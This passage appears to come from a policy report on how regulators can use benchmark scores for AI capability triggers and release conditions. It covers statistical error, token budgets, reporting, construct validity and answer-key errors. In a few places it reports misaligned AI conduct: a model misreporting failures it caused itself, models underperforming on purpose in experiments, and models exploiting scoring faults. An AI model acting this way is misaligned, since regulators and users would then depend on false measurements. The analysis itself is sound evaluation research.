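Even a test run without errors leaves some uncertainty, because a different set of equally hard questions would have produced a different score. This matters most when models have similar scores, such as GPT-4o, at 0.993 on the Centre's combined scale, and Mistral Large, at 0.942. GPT-4o did better on three of the four tests, while Mistral Large was eight points ahead on MATH-level-5. Each correct answer on GPQA-diamond adds 3.27/198, or about 0.0165, to the combined score, so about three more correct answers would close the gap of 0.051.

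For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Multiplying it by the test's weight in the formula gives that test's contribution to the error in the combined score. The calculation below assumes a single run of each test with its usual full set of questions.

| Test | Assumed questions | GPT-4o's result | Standard error | Weight | Weighted error |
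|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.735 | 0.004 | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 0.439 | 0.035 | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 0.476 | 0.014 | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.902 | 0.023 | 1.98 | 0.046 |

Because the errors are independent, their squares add up:

$$\sqrt{0.010^2 + 0.115^2 + 0.032^2 + 0.046^2} \approx 0.13$$

The sampling error is therefore about two and a half times the gap, and GPT-4o's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.24. GPQA-diamond accounts for about four-fifths of the variance because it has few questions and the largest weight. In their robustness tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues call random errors of 2.5 points big, but the choice of questions alone produces a larger error on GPQA-diamond.

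Mistral Large's score has almost the same error. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the error in the gap between their scores would be about 0.18. But both models answered the same questions, so some of the error cancels out. If their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the error in the gap would be about 0.13. Even if GPT-4o really is better by 0.051, Mistral Large would score higher on 35% to 39% of fresh question sets, so we can't tell from these data which model is more capable.

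### What repeated runs can fix

Running the same test again reduces only part of this error. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, and let the tester run all $n$ questions $K$ times. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nK}$$

Only the term for the noise between runs contains $K$. The other term reflects which questions happen to be in the test, and it shrinks only if the tester adds questions.

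In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a model always answers 60 correctly, never answers 80 correctly, and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its expected score is 45%.

| Runs | Error from noise between runs | Error from the choice of questions | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 1.1 points | 2.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.9 points | 3.0 points |
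| 100 | 0.2 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

After 100 runs, the tester knows almost exactly how well the model does on these 200 questions, but has only a rough idea of how it would do on similar ones. If the Centre's tests behaved like this one, three runs would lower the combined error only from 0.13 to about 0.11.

Both quantities are legitimate, so the tester must report which one an interval describes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends reporting the range expected over similar questions. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, that range is 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* estimates accuracy on similar questions with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. In tests on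 22 leading models and three benchmarks, this method measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression.

A simpler method is to resample the results. The tester draws tasks at random from the completed test, allowing repeats, then draws runs for each task in the same way, and recalculates the score. AISI did this 1,000 times to produce the error bands on its chart of cyber skills. The spread of the recalculated scores reflects chance in both the choice of tasks and the results of individual runs.

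### A rule for close scores

A rule should specify in advance what happens when a score is too close to the cut-off to call. One workable version has four steps:

1. Before testing, the regulator sets a margin, such as 1.96 standard errors on each side of the cut-off.
2. A score outside the margin stands.
3. If a score falls inside, the tester adds new questions instead of repeating the old ones.
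4. If it is still inside, the model counts as having crossed a capability trigger, or as having failed a release condition.

If the cut-off were GPT-4o's score, three other models in the Centre's table would be within the margin: Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. Amazon's Nova Pro, which scored 0.739, would be just outside it.

Adding questions reduces the error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. Bringing the margin below 0.051 would take about 24 times as many questions on every test, so GPQA-diamond would need about 4,800. Nobody is likely to write that many for one disputed model, so most close cases will end at the fourth step.

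That step is justified because a missed danger usually does more harm than a needless review. If a release condition requires 95% refusals and the test has 400 requests, a developer would need about 388 refusals instead of 380 to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above the limit. A larger test would lower the percentage of refusals needed, which gives developers a reason to test thoroughly.

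A developer could fairly object that the fourth step lowers the trigger without notice. The regulator should publish the margin with the cut-off, and shouldn't add a margin if the cut-off already allows for measurement error.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free program that analyzes a spreadsheet of results for each question. It calculates intervals wide enough to allow for many comparisons at once and marks the models that are statistically tied.

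### DeepSeek-R1: a strong model with a failing score

An ordinary confidence interval can make a wrong result look precise if the test did not give the model a fair chance. In the Centre's table, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, scored −2.658 because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, scored 1.827. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, below the 65% minimum, so the proposal's first step would have cleared it without further tests.

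Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and warn that there may be others like it. R1's score of 7.1% on GPQA-diamond was a sign that something was wrong, since each question has four options and guessing would give about 25%. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, probably had a similar problem. It scored 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%.

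A token limit can also produce a score that is believable but too low. A model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right scores 48%, which looks like the result of a mediocre model. The tester should report the share of answers that the limit cut off. If that share is more than a percent or two, the tester should raise the limit and rerun the unfinished questions before anyone uses the score to clear the model.

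### How far the budget moves a score

On harder tasks, a model may finish its answer and still do much better with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could also submit several answers to a task, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was right. When a model's working text grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary.

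| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt | Extended budget | Average gain from the larger budget | Average gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
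| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. But an 11-point change is far larger than the differences that decide most close cases, and the models had not changed.

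Budgets matter in software too, where the gains were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the tester told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without that feedback. A rule should allow such feedback only where a real user would have it. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but a person who asks a difficult history question has no answer key to check the response against.

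McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple setup for every model and regard the results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Better tools or software tailored to one benchmark might raise scores further. The experiment did not measure the effect of individual tools, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how much a missing file editor would lower a model's score.

The token budget can greatly change the result of a cyber test. AISI estimated the best models' time horizon, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. The horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Under a rule with an eight-hour cut-off, these models would exceed the threshold only if tested at the larger budget.

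Longer tasks need more tokens. Across the cyber and software tasks AISI studied, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute and millions on work that takes an hour. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that worry a regulator most. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

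Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. Suppose a reference model scores 40% with one million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while a new model scores 38% and 60%. A regulator that tested only with one million tokens would conclude that the new model is slightly worse and miss its 15-point lead at 50 million. This error would probably grow with each generation of models.

### Which budget a rule should name

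The simplest choice is a fixed number of tokens, which lets the regulator treat every model alike. For a relative standard such as the EU's high-impact capabilities, the tester should run the reference model and the new model at the same token budgets.

For a rule about misuse, the test budget should depend on what an attacker could afford. AISI notes that large token budgets become more accessible as the price of tokens falls, so a limit in money would reflect attackers' resources better than a limit in tokens.

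Large token budgets make testing expensive. AISI's set of 71 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $17,750, while Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a limit of $1,000 for a benchmark. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 2.8 million tokens per attempt, close to the budget at which AISI measured two hours instead of 14. An attacker with one target needs only one success, and a single attempt with 50 million tokens would cost $50.

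A regulator can save money by starting with a small token budget. If a model crosses a capability trigger with 2.5 million tokens, a larger budget is unnecessary. Only models that do not cross it need more tokens, and only on tasks they have not yet solved, because a low score on a small budget does not show that a model is below the trigger.

To decide when to stop, the tester can check whether the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget $B$ with the score at half of it:

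$$g = \frac{\text{score}(B) - \text{score}(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This gives the growth rate $g$, in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth below one point as weak. If a model scores 52% with 25 million tokens and 55% with 50 million, $g$ is about 10 and the score is still rising quickly. At that rate, the model would reach a cut-off of 60% with about 160 million tokens, which would cost about $160 at the assumed price. The regulator should not clear such a model based on its 55% score.

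All ten models tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so if a rule required testing until scores stopped rising, testing might never end. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the points at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks, and on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. Until these are ready, a rule could name two or three token budgets, apply the cut-off to the score at the largest, and treat a score just below the cut-off as inconclusive if it is still rising steeply.

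### What the report must contain

A reader who sees only "66%" cannot tell which budget, prompt or version produced it. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, AISI's summary of the measurement network's discussions, records agreement that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its report. The EU's Code of Practice also requires reproducible evaluations. Here is an invented report for a rule with a trigger at 68%:

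| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether Model X crosses the 68% cyber trigger |
| Model | Version of 3 March, run on the developer's own servers, safeguards off |
| Test | 400 tasks, version 1.2, of which 150 are secret |
| Set-up | Full prompt attached; shell, Python and file editor; no internet access; high reasoning effort |
| Budget | 51% with 1 million tokens, 61% with 5 million, 66% with 10 million |
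| Attempts | Three per task, averaged |
| Marking | Automatic checks; exact code version attached |
| Result | 66%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 70% over similar tasks |
| Faults | Budget cut off 2% of attempts; model refused 1% |
| Changes | Two earlier prompts, tested on separate tasks, with results |
| Interests | Developer paid for the test; an outside laboratory ran it |

The tester should also keep the full logs for the regulator. In this example, the trigger lies inside the interval and the score is still rising, so the model would count as having crossed the trigger unless further testing showed otherwise. The model would have been cleared if the tester had reported only the headline score.

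Because some questions and attack methods have to stay secret, ISED suggests different versions of the report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The public version can still describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, and include harmless examples.

The measurement network did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. A fixed template suits a benchmark threshold better than it suits research, because a regulator has to compare many reports on the same test. Adding a space to describe unusual problems would cover most of what the template misses.

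### Who should run the test

Developers can test earliest and know best how to get good results from their models, but they also have a stake in the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let providers run the tests themselves, but if the regulator gets a substantially better result "with the same methods", the regulator's result takes precedence. A provider could therefore choose a poor method, describe it honestly, and keep its low score. For a capability trigger, any properly documented result that is clearly higher should count, whichever method produced it.

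Outside testers have less reason to favour a particular result, although ISED recommends that they disclose any relationship with the developer. Their main difficulty is access, because a tester who can use only the public version of a model may see refusals where a version without safeguards would answer. US government testers have partly solved this problem. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The new agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI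 partnership*.

NIST also runs a broader service in which developers submit models for testing on data the developers cannot see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the service's first subjects. The programme is voluntary and its results do not determine whether a model may be released, but it shows that a public body can keep developers from seeing the questions or doing the scoring.

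Independent testing of every model would be slow and expensive, so a regulator could let developers run the first test and then rerun part of it itself. Reusing the same questions reduces the number it needs to rerun, because the choice of questions then affects both results equally. Suppose a developer's reported score on the invented 200-question test above is ten points too low. If the regulator reruns 50 of the questions once, it has about a 57% chance of detecting the shortfall at the usual 5% error rate. Rerunning 100 questions raises the chance to about 83%.

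The regulator should repeat the test for every model that scores near the cut-off, and for a random sample of those that score far below it. Without the sample, the regulator would never retest a model whose original test went as badly wrong as DeepSeek-R1's. The developer should share its best prompts and tools, and the outside tester should be free to try others. For release conditions, an independent tester should run the entire final test, because a false pass can put an unsafe model in users' hands.

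## Checking that the score still measures the capability

A regulator can run a test correctly and still learn little about the capability its rule concerns. The tasks may require the wrong skills, or the answer key may contain mistakes. Models can also improve at a test faster than at other tasks, even if nobody tries to manipulate the result.

### A simple model of a score

A score $S$ has three parts:

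$$S = C + T + E$$

$C$ is the capability, the average score the model would get over all the tasks the rule covers. $T$ is test-specific skill, such as familiarity with a question format or with the kind of software bug common in one benchmark. $E$ is noise from the chance selection of questions and random variation between runs. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the noise but not the effect of test-specific skill.

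Developers often choose between training methods by comparing benchmark scores, so their models tend to acquire some test-specific skill along the way. Suppose a developer's next round of training would add 10 points of capability if all of it were general. If all of it went into practice on tasks that resemble the test, it would add 30 points of test-specific skill and no capability. Leaving noise aside, the developer gets these results:

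| Training aimed at the test | Gain in capability | Gain in test-specific skill | Gain in score | Share of score gain that is capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 12 | 75% |
| 30% | 7 | 9 | 16 | 44% |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |

The score rises twice as much in the last row as in the first, but capability rises only half as much. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the last approach worked best.

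A regulator can separate capability from test-specific skill by giving the old and new versions of a model a second test of the same capability, written by different people in a different format. If the new version scores 16 points higher than the old one on the official test but only 7 points higher on a second test of similar difficulty, about 9 of the 16 points probably come from skill specific to the official test.

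Using many benchmarks also helps, because their separate quirks partly cancel out. Kearns (2026) makes this argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, but finds a problem with the usual ways of combining scores. In data from a public leaderboard of language models, the main factor behind the scores was largely a stand-in for model size. The same problem affects principal component analysis, the method in the Joint Research Centre proposal, so a regulator that used it might end up largely estimating how many parameters a model has.

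The danger is probably smaller for that formula, which ranks Qwen2.5-72B above the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities determine scores, with some measurement error. Its capability estimates predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the existing method based on scaling laws did.

### What the questions cover

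If none of a benchmark's tasks require a capability, no statistical method can recover that capability from the score. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps by comparing 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The questions come from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the social-bias test BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam.

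Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. They first checked the model's labels against experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark |
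|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
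| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things. Two propensities, colluding with other AI models and coming into conflict with them, also had no questions.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. Harmful manipulation has 88.2% of the questions, against 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. But manipulation is poorly covered too, because nearly all its questions concern hallucination or bias. Only 642 test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

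Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The 115,700 questions attributed to MMLU appear to include about 100,000 practice questions taken from other datasets, since the test itself has about 14,000. The labeller also marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and it marked the same number as testing hallucination. The exam consists of difficult academic questions, so the harmful-use label is probably wrong in most cases.

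The study also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and its six benchmarks include no specialised test of hacking or AI research. The zeros therefore describe popular question-and-answer benchmarks. Better tests exist for some of these dangers, such as the RE-Bench tasks Google DeepMind uses. But a regulator could not learn much about hacking from 31 questions among nearly 195,000. It would need to add specialised tests before treating a general score as evidence about any of the Code's risks, except perhaps the most familiar kinds of misinformation.

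### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A question about computer security may test memory of terms rather than the ability to break into a system, so a benchmark needs more than questions on the right subject. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. They developed the idea for qualities such as personality that nobody can observe directly.

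*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", so only about two in five benchmarks measured something with a widely agreed definition.

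The reviewers found weaknesses at later stages as well:

- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% chose some of their questions because the data were easy to obtain.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

A benchmark built from easily available questions can misrepresent a model's ability. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on these problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

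A test may also require unrelated skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems on a cyber test but misformats 15% of its answers, right and wrong alike. It scores 68%, below a cut-off of 70%. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model retry, which would show that this model belongs above the cut-off.

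The review covers academic benchmarks, so it may not describe tests that governments and AI companies build for their own use. Its categories also required judgement, and two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale like the one for Bench-2-CoP. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how common these weaknesses are.

Eriksson and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings instead of examining benchmarks one by one. They criticised weak construct validity, poor documentation and the habit of testing a model once, in isolation, when people use it repeatedly and alongside other software. The last criticism matters for rules about misuse because an attacker would use a model over many sessions and check its work along the way.

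A regulator could apply these findings by asking a benchmark's designers for a written argument that connects the tasks to the legal term. For "advanced cyber capabilities", the argument would have to explain which stages of an attack the tasks represent and which they leave out. If the designers cannot explain this, the regulator should choose another test.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a well-designed test understates capability if it marks correct answers as wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading faults, in which the marking software rejects a correct answer because of its format. In one recurring mistake, the answer key to a mathematics problem treats a constant yearly percentage change as a constant yearly amount.

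*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an estimate that MMLU's answer key is wrong on about 6.7% of questions, with most of the errors in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. GPQA-diamond has a substantially lower error rate because experts validated its questions. The Joint Research Centre formula uses MMLU-Pro, which kept some of MMLU's questions and replaced others, so the 6.7% is only a rough guide to MMLU-Pro's error rate. The errors in virology are a problem for a regulator worried about biological weapons, who would look at that subject first.

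An error rate of 6.7% can change which side of a cut-off a model falls on. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 74% of four-option questions and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It scores $0.933 \times 74\%$, or 69.0 points, on the sound questions. On the faulty ones, where the key lists a wrong option as correct, it is marked right only when it chooses that same option, which adds 0.6 points. Its total is 69.6%, below a cut-off of 70%, even though it knows the right answer to 74% of the questions.

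A perfect model would score 93.3% on the same test because some answers in the key are wrong. If a model scores much higher, it is giving some of those wrong answers, perhaps because it has seen them before.

Coding benchmarks have even more mistakes. OpenAI used to recommend SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it had found to be badly designed and contaminated. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

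OpenAI's software picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number may be higher.

The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was a test that checked too little, which would explain many of these passes but not all. To pass the rest, the model must have met requirements that were unstated, misleading or unnecessarily strict, either by guessing well or because it had seen the solution.

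OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, having already rejected SWE-bench Verified. This is a problem for the Joint Research Centre proposal, which suggests using a 50-task subset of Verified. A regulator that wants to use such a subset should have engineers check all 50 tasks, which is much less work than checking 500. They should look at the tasks that models pass as well as those they fail, because a test that checks too little is easy to overlook when every model passes it.

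### Comparing scores with real work

A more direct way to check a benchmark is to have people judge the same work by the standards of their job. METR did this for code in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one.

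The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness. The adjusted rates were still about 24 points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. Using the adjusted gap, a model that scores 60% on the tests might produce an acceptable change about 36% of the time.

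Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem. METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer could revise the work. Better prompts might also have solved many of the style problems.

How much this gap matters depends on the rule. Poor style would matter to a company that wants to replace programmers, but not to a criminal who needs an attack program to work only once. A regulator concerned with cyber-attacks should therefore count only the failures of function. It should also remember that, as Epoch AI points out, SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, which is very different from planning an attack.

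The gap between scores and useful work appears to be wider for open-ended research. Benchmarks for AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Epoch AI's InnovationEval instead requires a model to invent a new training method, test it and improve it. In the first tests, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, each model received 3,000 GPU-hours and tried to match a recently published method it had never seen.

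GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The 15% figure accounts for Sol's method slowing training considerably, and a more generous reading gives 35%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods instead of inventing one. Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training data did better but still didn't match it.

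These results come from a single invention, so they can't establish how often models would succeed across AI research. They do support the caution about engineering tests such as RE-Bench. A high score on such a test is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't show that the model can replace a researcher.

Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set the token budget in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

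The same work can therefore count as 65% or as zero, depending on whether the rule gives credit for parts of a task. Zero slightly understates the models' usefulness, because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do. A later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for employees.

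Scores on other measures of real work are rising fast, though from a low level. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, and people compare the results with a professional's. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Better supporting software explains part of that increase.

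Studies like these are too slow and expensive to run on every model. A regulator could instead commission one each year on a few models near the cut-off and use it to check what the cheaper benchmark score means. These studies may become more difficult with each generation of models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

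### Safety scores that track capability

Safety benchmarks can also fail by measuring how capable a model is instead of how safely it behaves. Prandi and colleagues cite research on this problem, called "safetywashing", in which general ability and scale explain much of a high safety score.

Their own data contain a likely example. Most of the questions they class as tests of hallucination come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Suppose an old model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 such questions and a new one knows 900, and each invents an answer whenever it doesn't know. The hallucination rate falls from 30% to 10%, even though the new model is just as likely as the old one to invent an answer when it doesn't know.

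Questions about ethics have the same weakness. Prandi and colleagues found 813 questions on misalignment (a model's tendency to act against human intentions), but most test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A capable model can describe Kant's views correctly even if it would misuse access to a bank account.

To detect this problem, a regulator can compare each model's safety score with the score that its capability would predict. Suppose that across earlier models the relationship is

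$$\text{expected safety score} = 22 + 0.8 \times \text{capability score}$$

Suppose two new models score 90% on the safety test. The first has a capability score of 80, for which the formula predicts a safety score of 86%, so it did four points better than expected. The second has a capability score of 90, for which the formula predicts 94%, so it did four points worse. If capability scores predict nearly all the differences in safety scores between models, the safety test adds little to what the regulator already knows.

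A safety gain that comes from capability can still be real. Patients benefit if a model gives less false medical advice, whether it has become more honest or has learned more medicine. But the regulator cannot use a safety score that rises with capability to detect dangers that also grow with capability, such as skill at deceiving people. With such a score, a dual trigger of the kind Vanschoren proposes would be little better than a capability trigger alone, because both halves would measure roughly the same thing.

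Vanschoren mentions a survey that lists 144 safety evaluations. Many of them cover only one narrow aspect of safety, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. A regulator should prefer tests on which equally capable models get clearly different scores, since those differences are more likely to reflect how developers trained the models to behave.

### When the right order is enough

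A defender of benchmark thresholds can reply that a trigger only needs to put models near the cut-off in the right order, even if it measures capability imperfectly, and that rankings often stay much the same when the benchmark changes. In the Joint Research Centre's data, removing any one of the four tests left the ranking largely intact. METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models, despite the 24-point gap it found.

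The reply is strongest if the cut-off is a reference model's score. Faulty questions lower the scores of both the reference model and the new one, so most of the error cancels out. The same is true of the gap between automatic tests and maintainers' judgements if it is similar for both models. Other kinds of cut-off need more from the score:

| Rule | What the score has to get right |
|---|---|
| Trigger at a reference model's score | The order of models near that score |
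| Early warning 12 points below a dangerous level | The order and the distances between scores |
| Trigger based on a harm scenario | The actual chance of success at each stage of an attack |
| Release only if a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests | The actual refusal rate in use |

The size of the gap between two models' scores is much less reliable than their order. Claude Fable 5 is less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects to a professional standard, while GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The comparison is rough because the two results are for different versions of GPT-5.5, but it shows that a model can have a tiny lead on one index and a large lead on another.

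Even the ranking of models is reliable only if they have similar amounts of test-specific skill. If every developer's training adds ten points of that skill, the ranking does not change, but it becomes less reliable when some developers train for the test much more than others. The table below uses the score model above and assumes that its parts are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points for capability across models and 3 points for noise.

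| Lead in score | Chance that the leader is more capable, if test-specific skill varies little (standard deviation of 3 points) | Same chance, if it varies a lot (standard deviation of 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 62% | 54% |
| 5 points | 78% | 59% |
| 10 points | 94% | 68% |

A ten-point lead is good evidence that the higher-scoring model is more capable if the two models were trained similarly, but if their training was very different, it is not much better evidence than a two-point lead between similarly trained models. Most leads near the cut-off are small, so the order of models by capability is least certain there.

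In METR's data, GPT-5 passed the automatic tests on 61 of the issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A rule based on how useful the software is would probably have to rank the two differently from a rule based on whether the code passes its tests.

Using an old reference model's score as the cut-off creates a further problem if newer models have had more practice on the test. Suppose the reference model scores 60%, with 58 points from capability and two from test-specific skill. If a typical new model gets 12 points from test-specific skill, it reaches the cut-off with only 48 points of capability. A capability trigger would then lead to a needless review. On a safety test, a less safe model would pass, so a release condition needs fresh questions more urgently than a trigger does.

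To check whether the benchmark ranks models reliably near the cut-off, a regulator could give the six closest models, three on each side, a second benchmark of the same capability. If all six stay on the same side of the reference model, the regulator has some reason to trust the ranking. If two change sides by more than noise would explain, the regulator should send every model in that range for a fuller evaluation until it has a better test.

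## Detecting gamed scores

A score can become a poor measure of a capability even when everyone acts in good faith, but developers and models have also manipulated scores. Most documented cases involve scores that are too high, since companies compete on public leaderboards and train their models to score well. There is much less evidence about scores that are too low, although capability triggers create an incentive for low scores.

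| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's doing | Reporting only the best of many versions, or training on test questions | Possible in experiments, but no company is publicly known to have done it to avoid a rule |
| Model's doing | Exploiting faults in the scoring | Seen in experiments |

### Reporting only the best version

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4 and Google tested ten, while academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

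To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the advantage but report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

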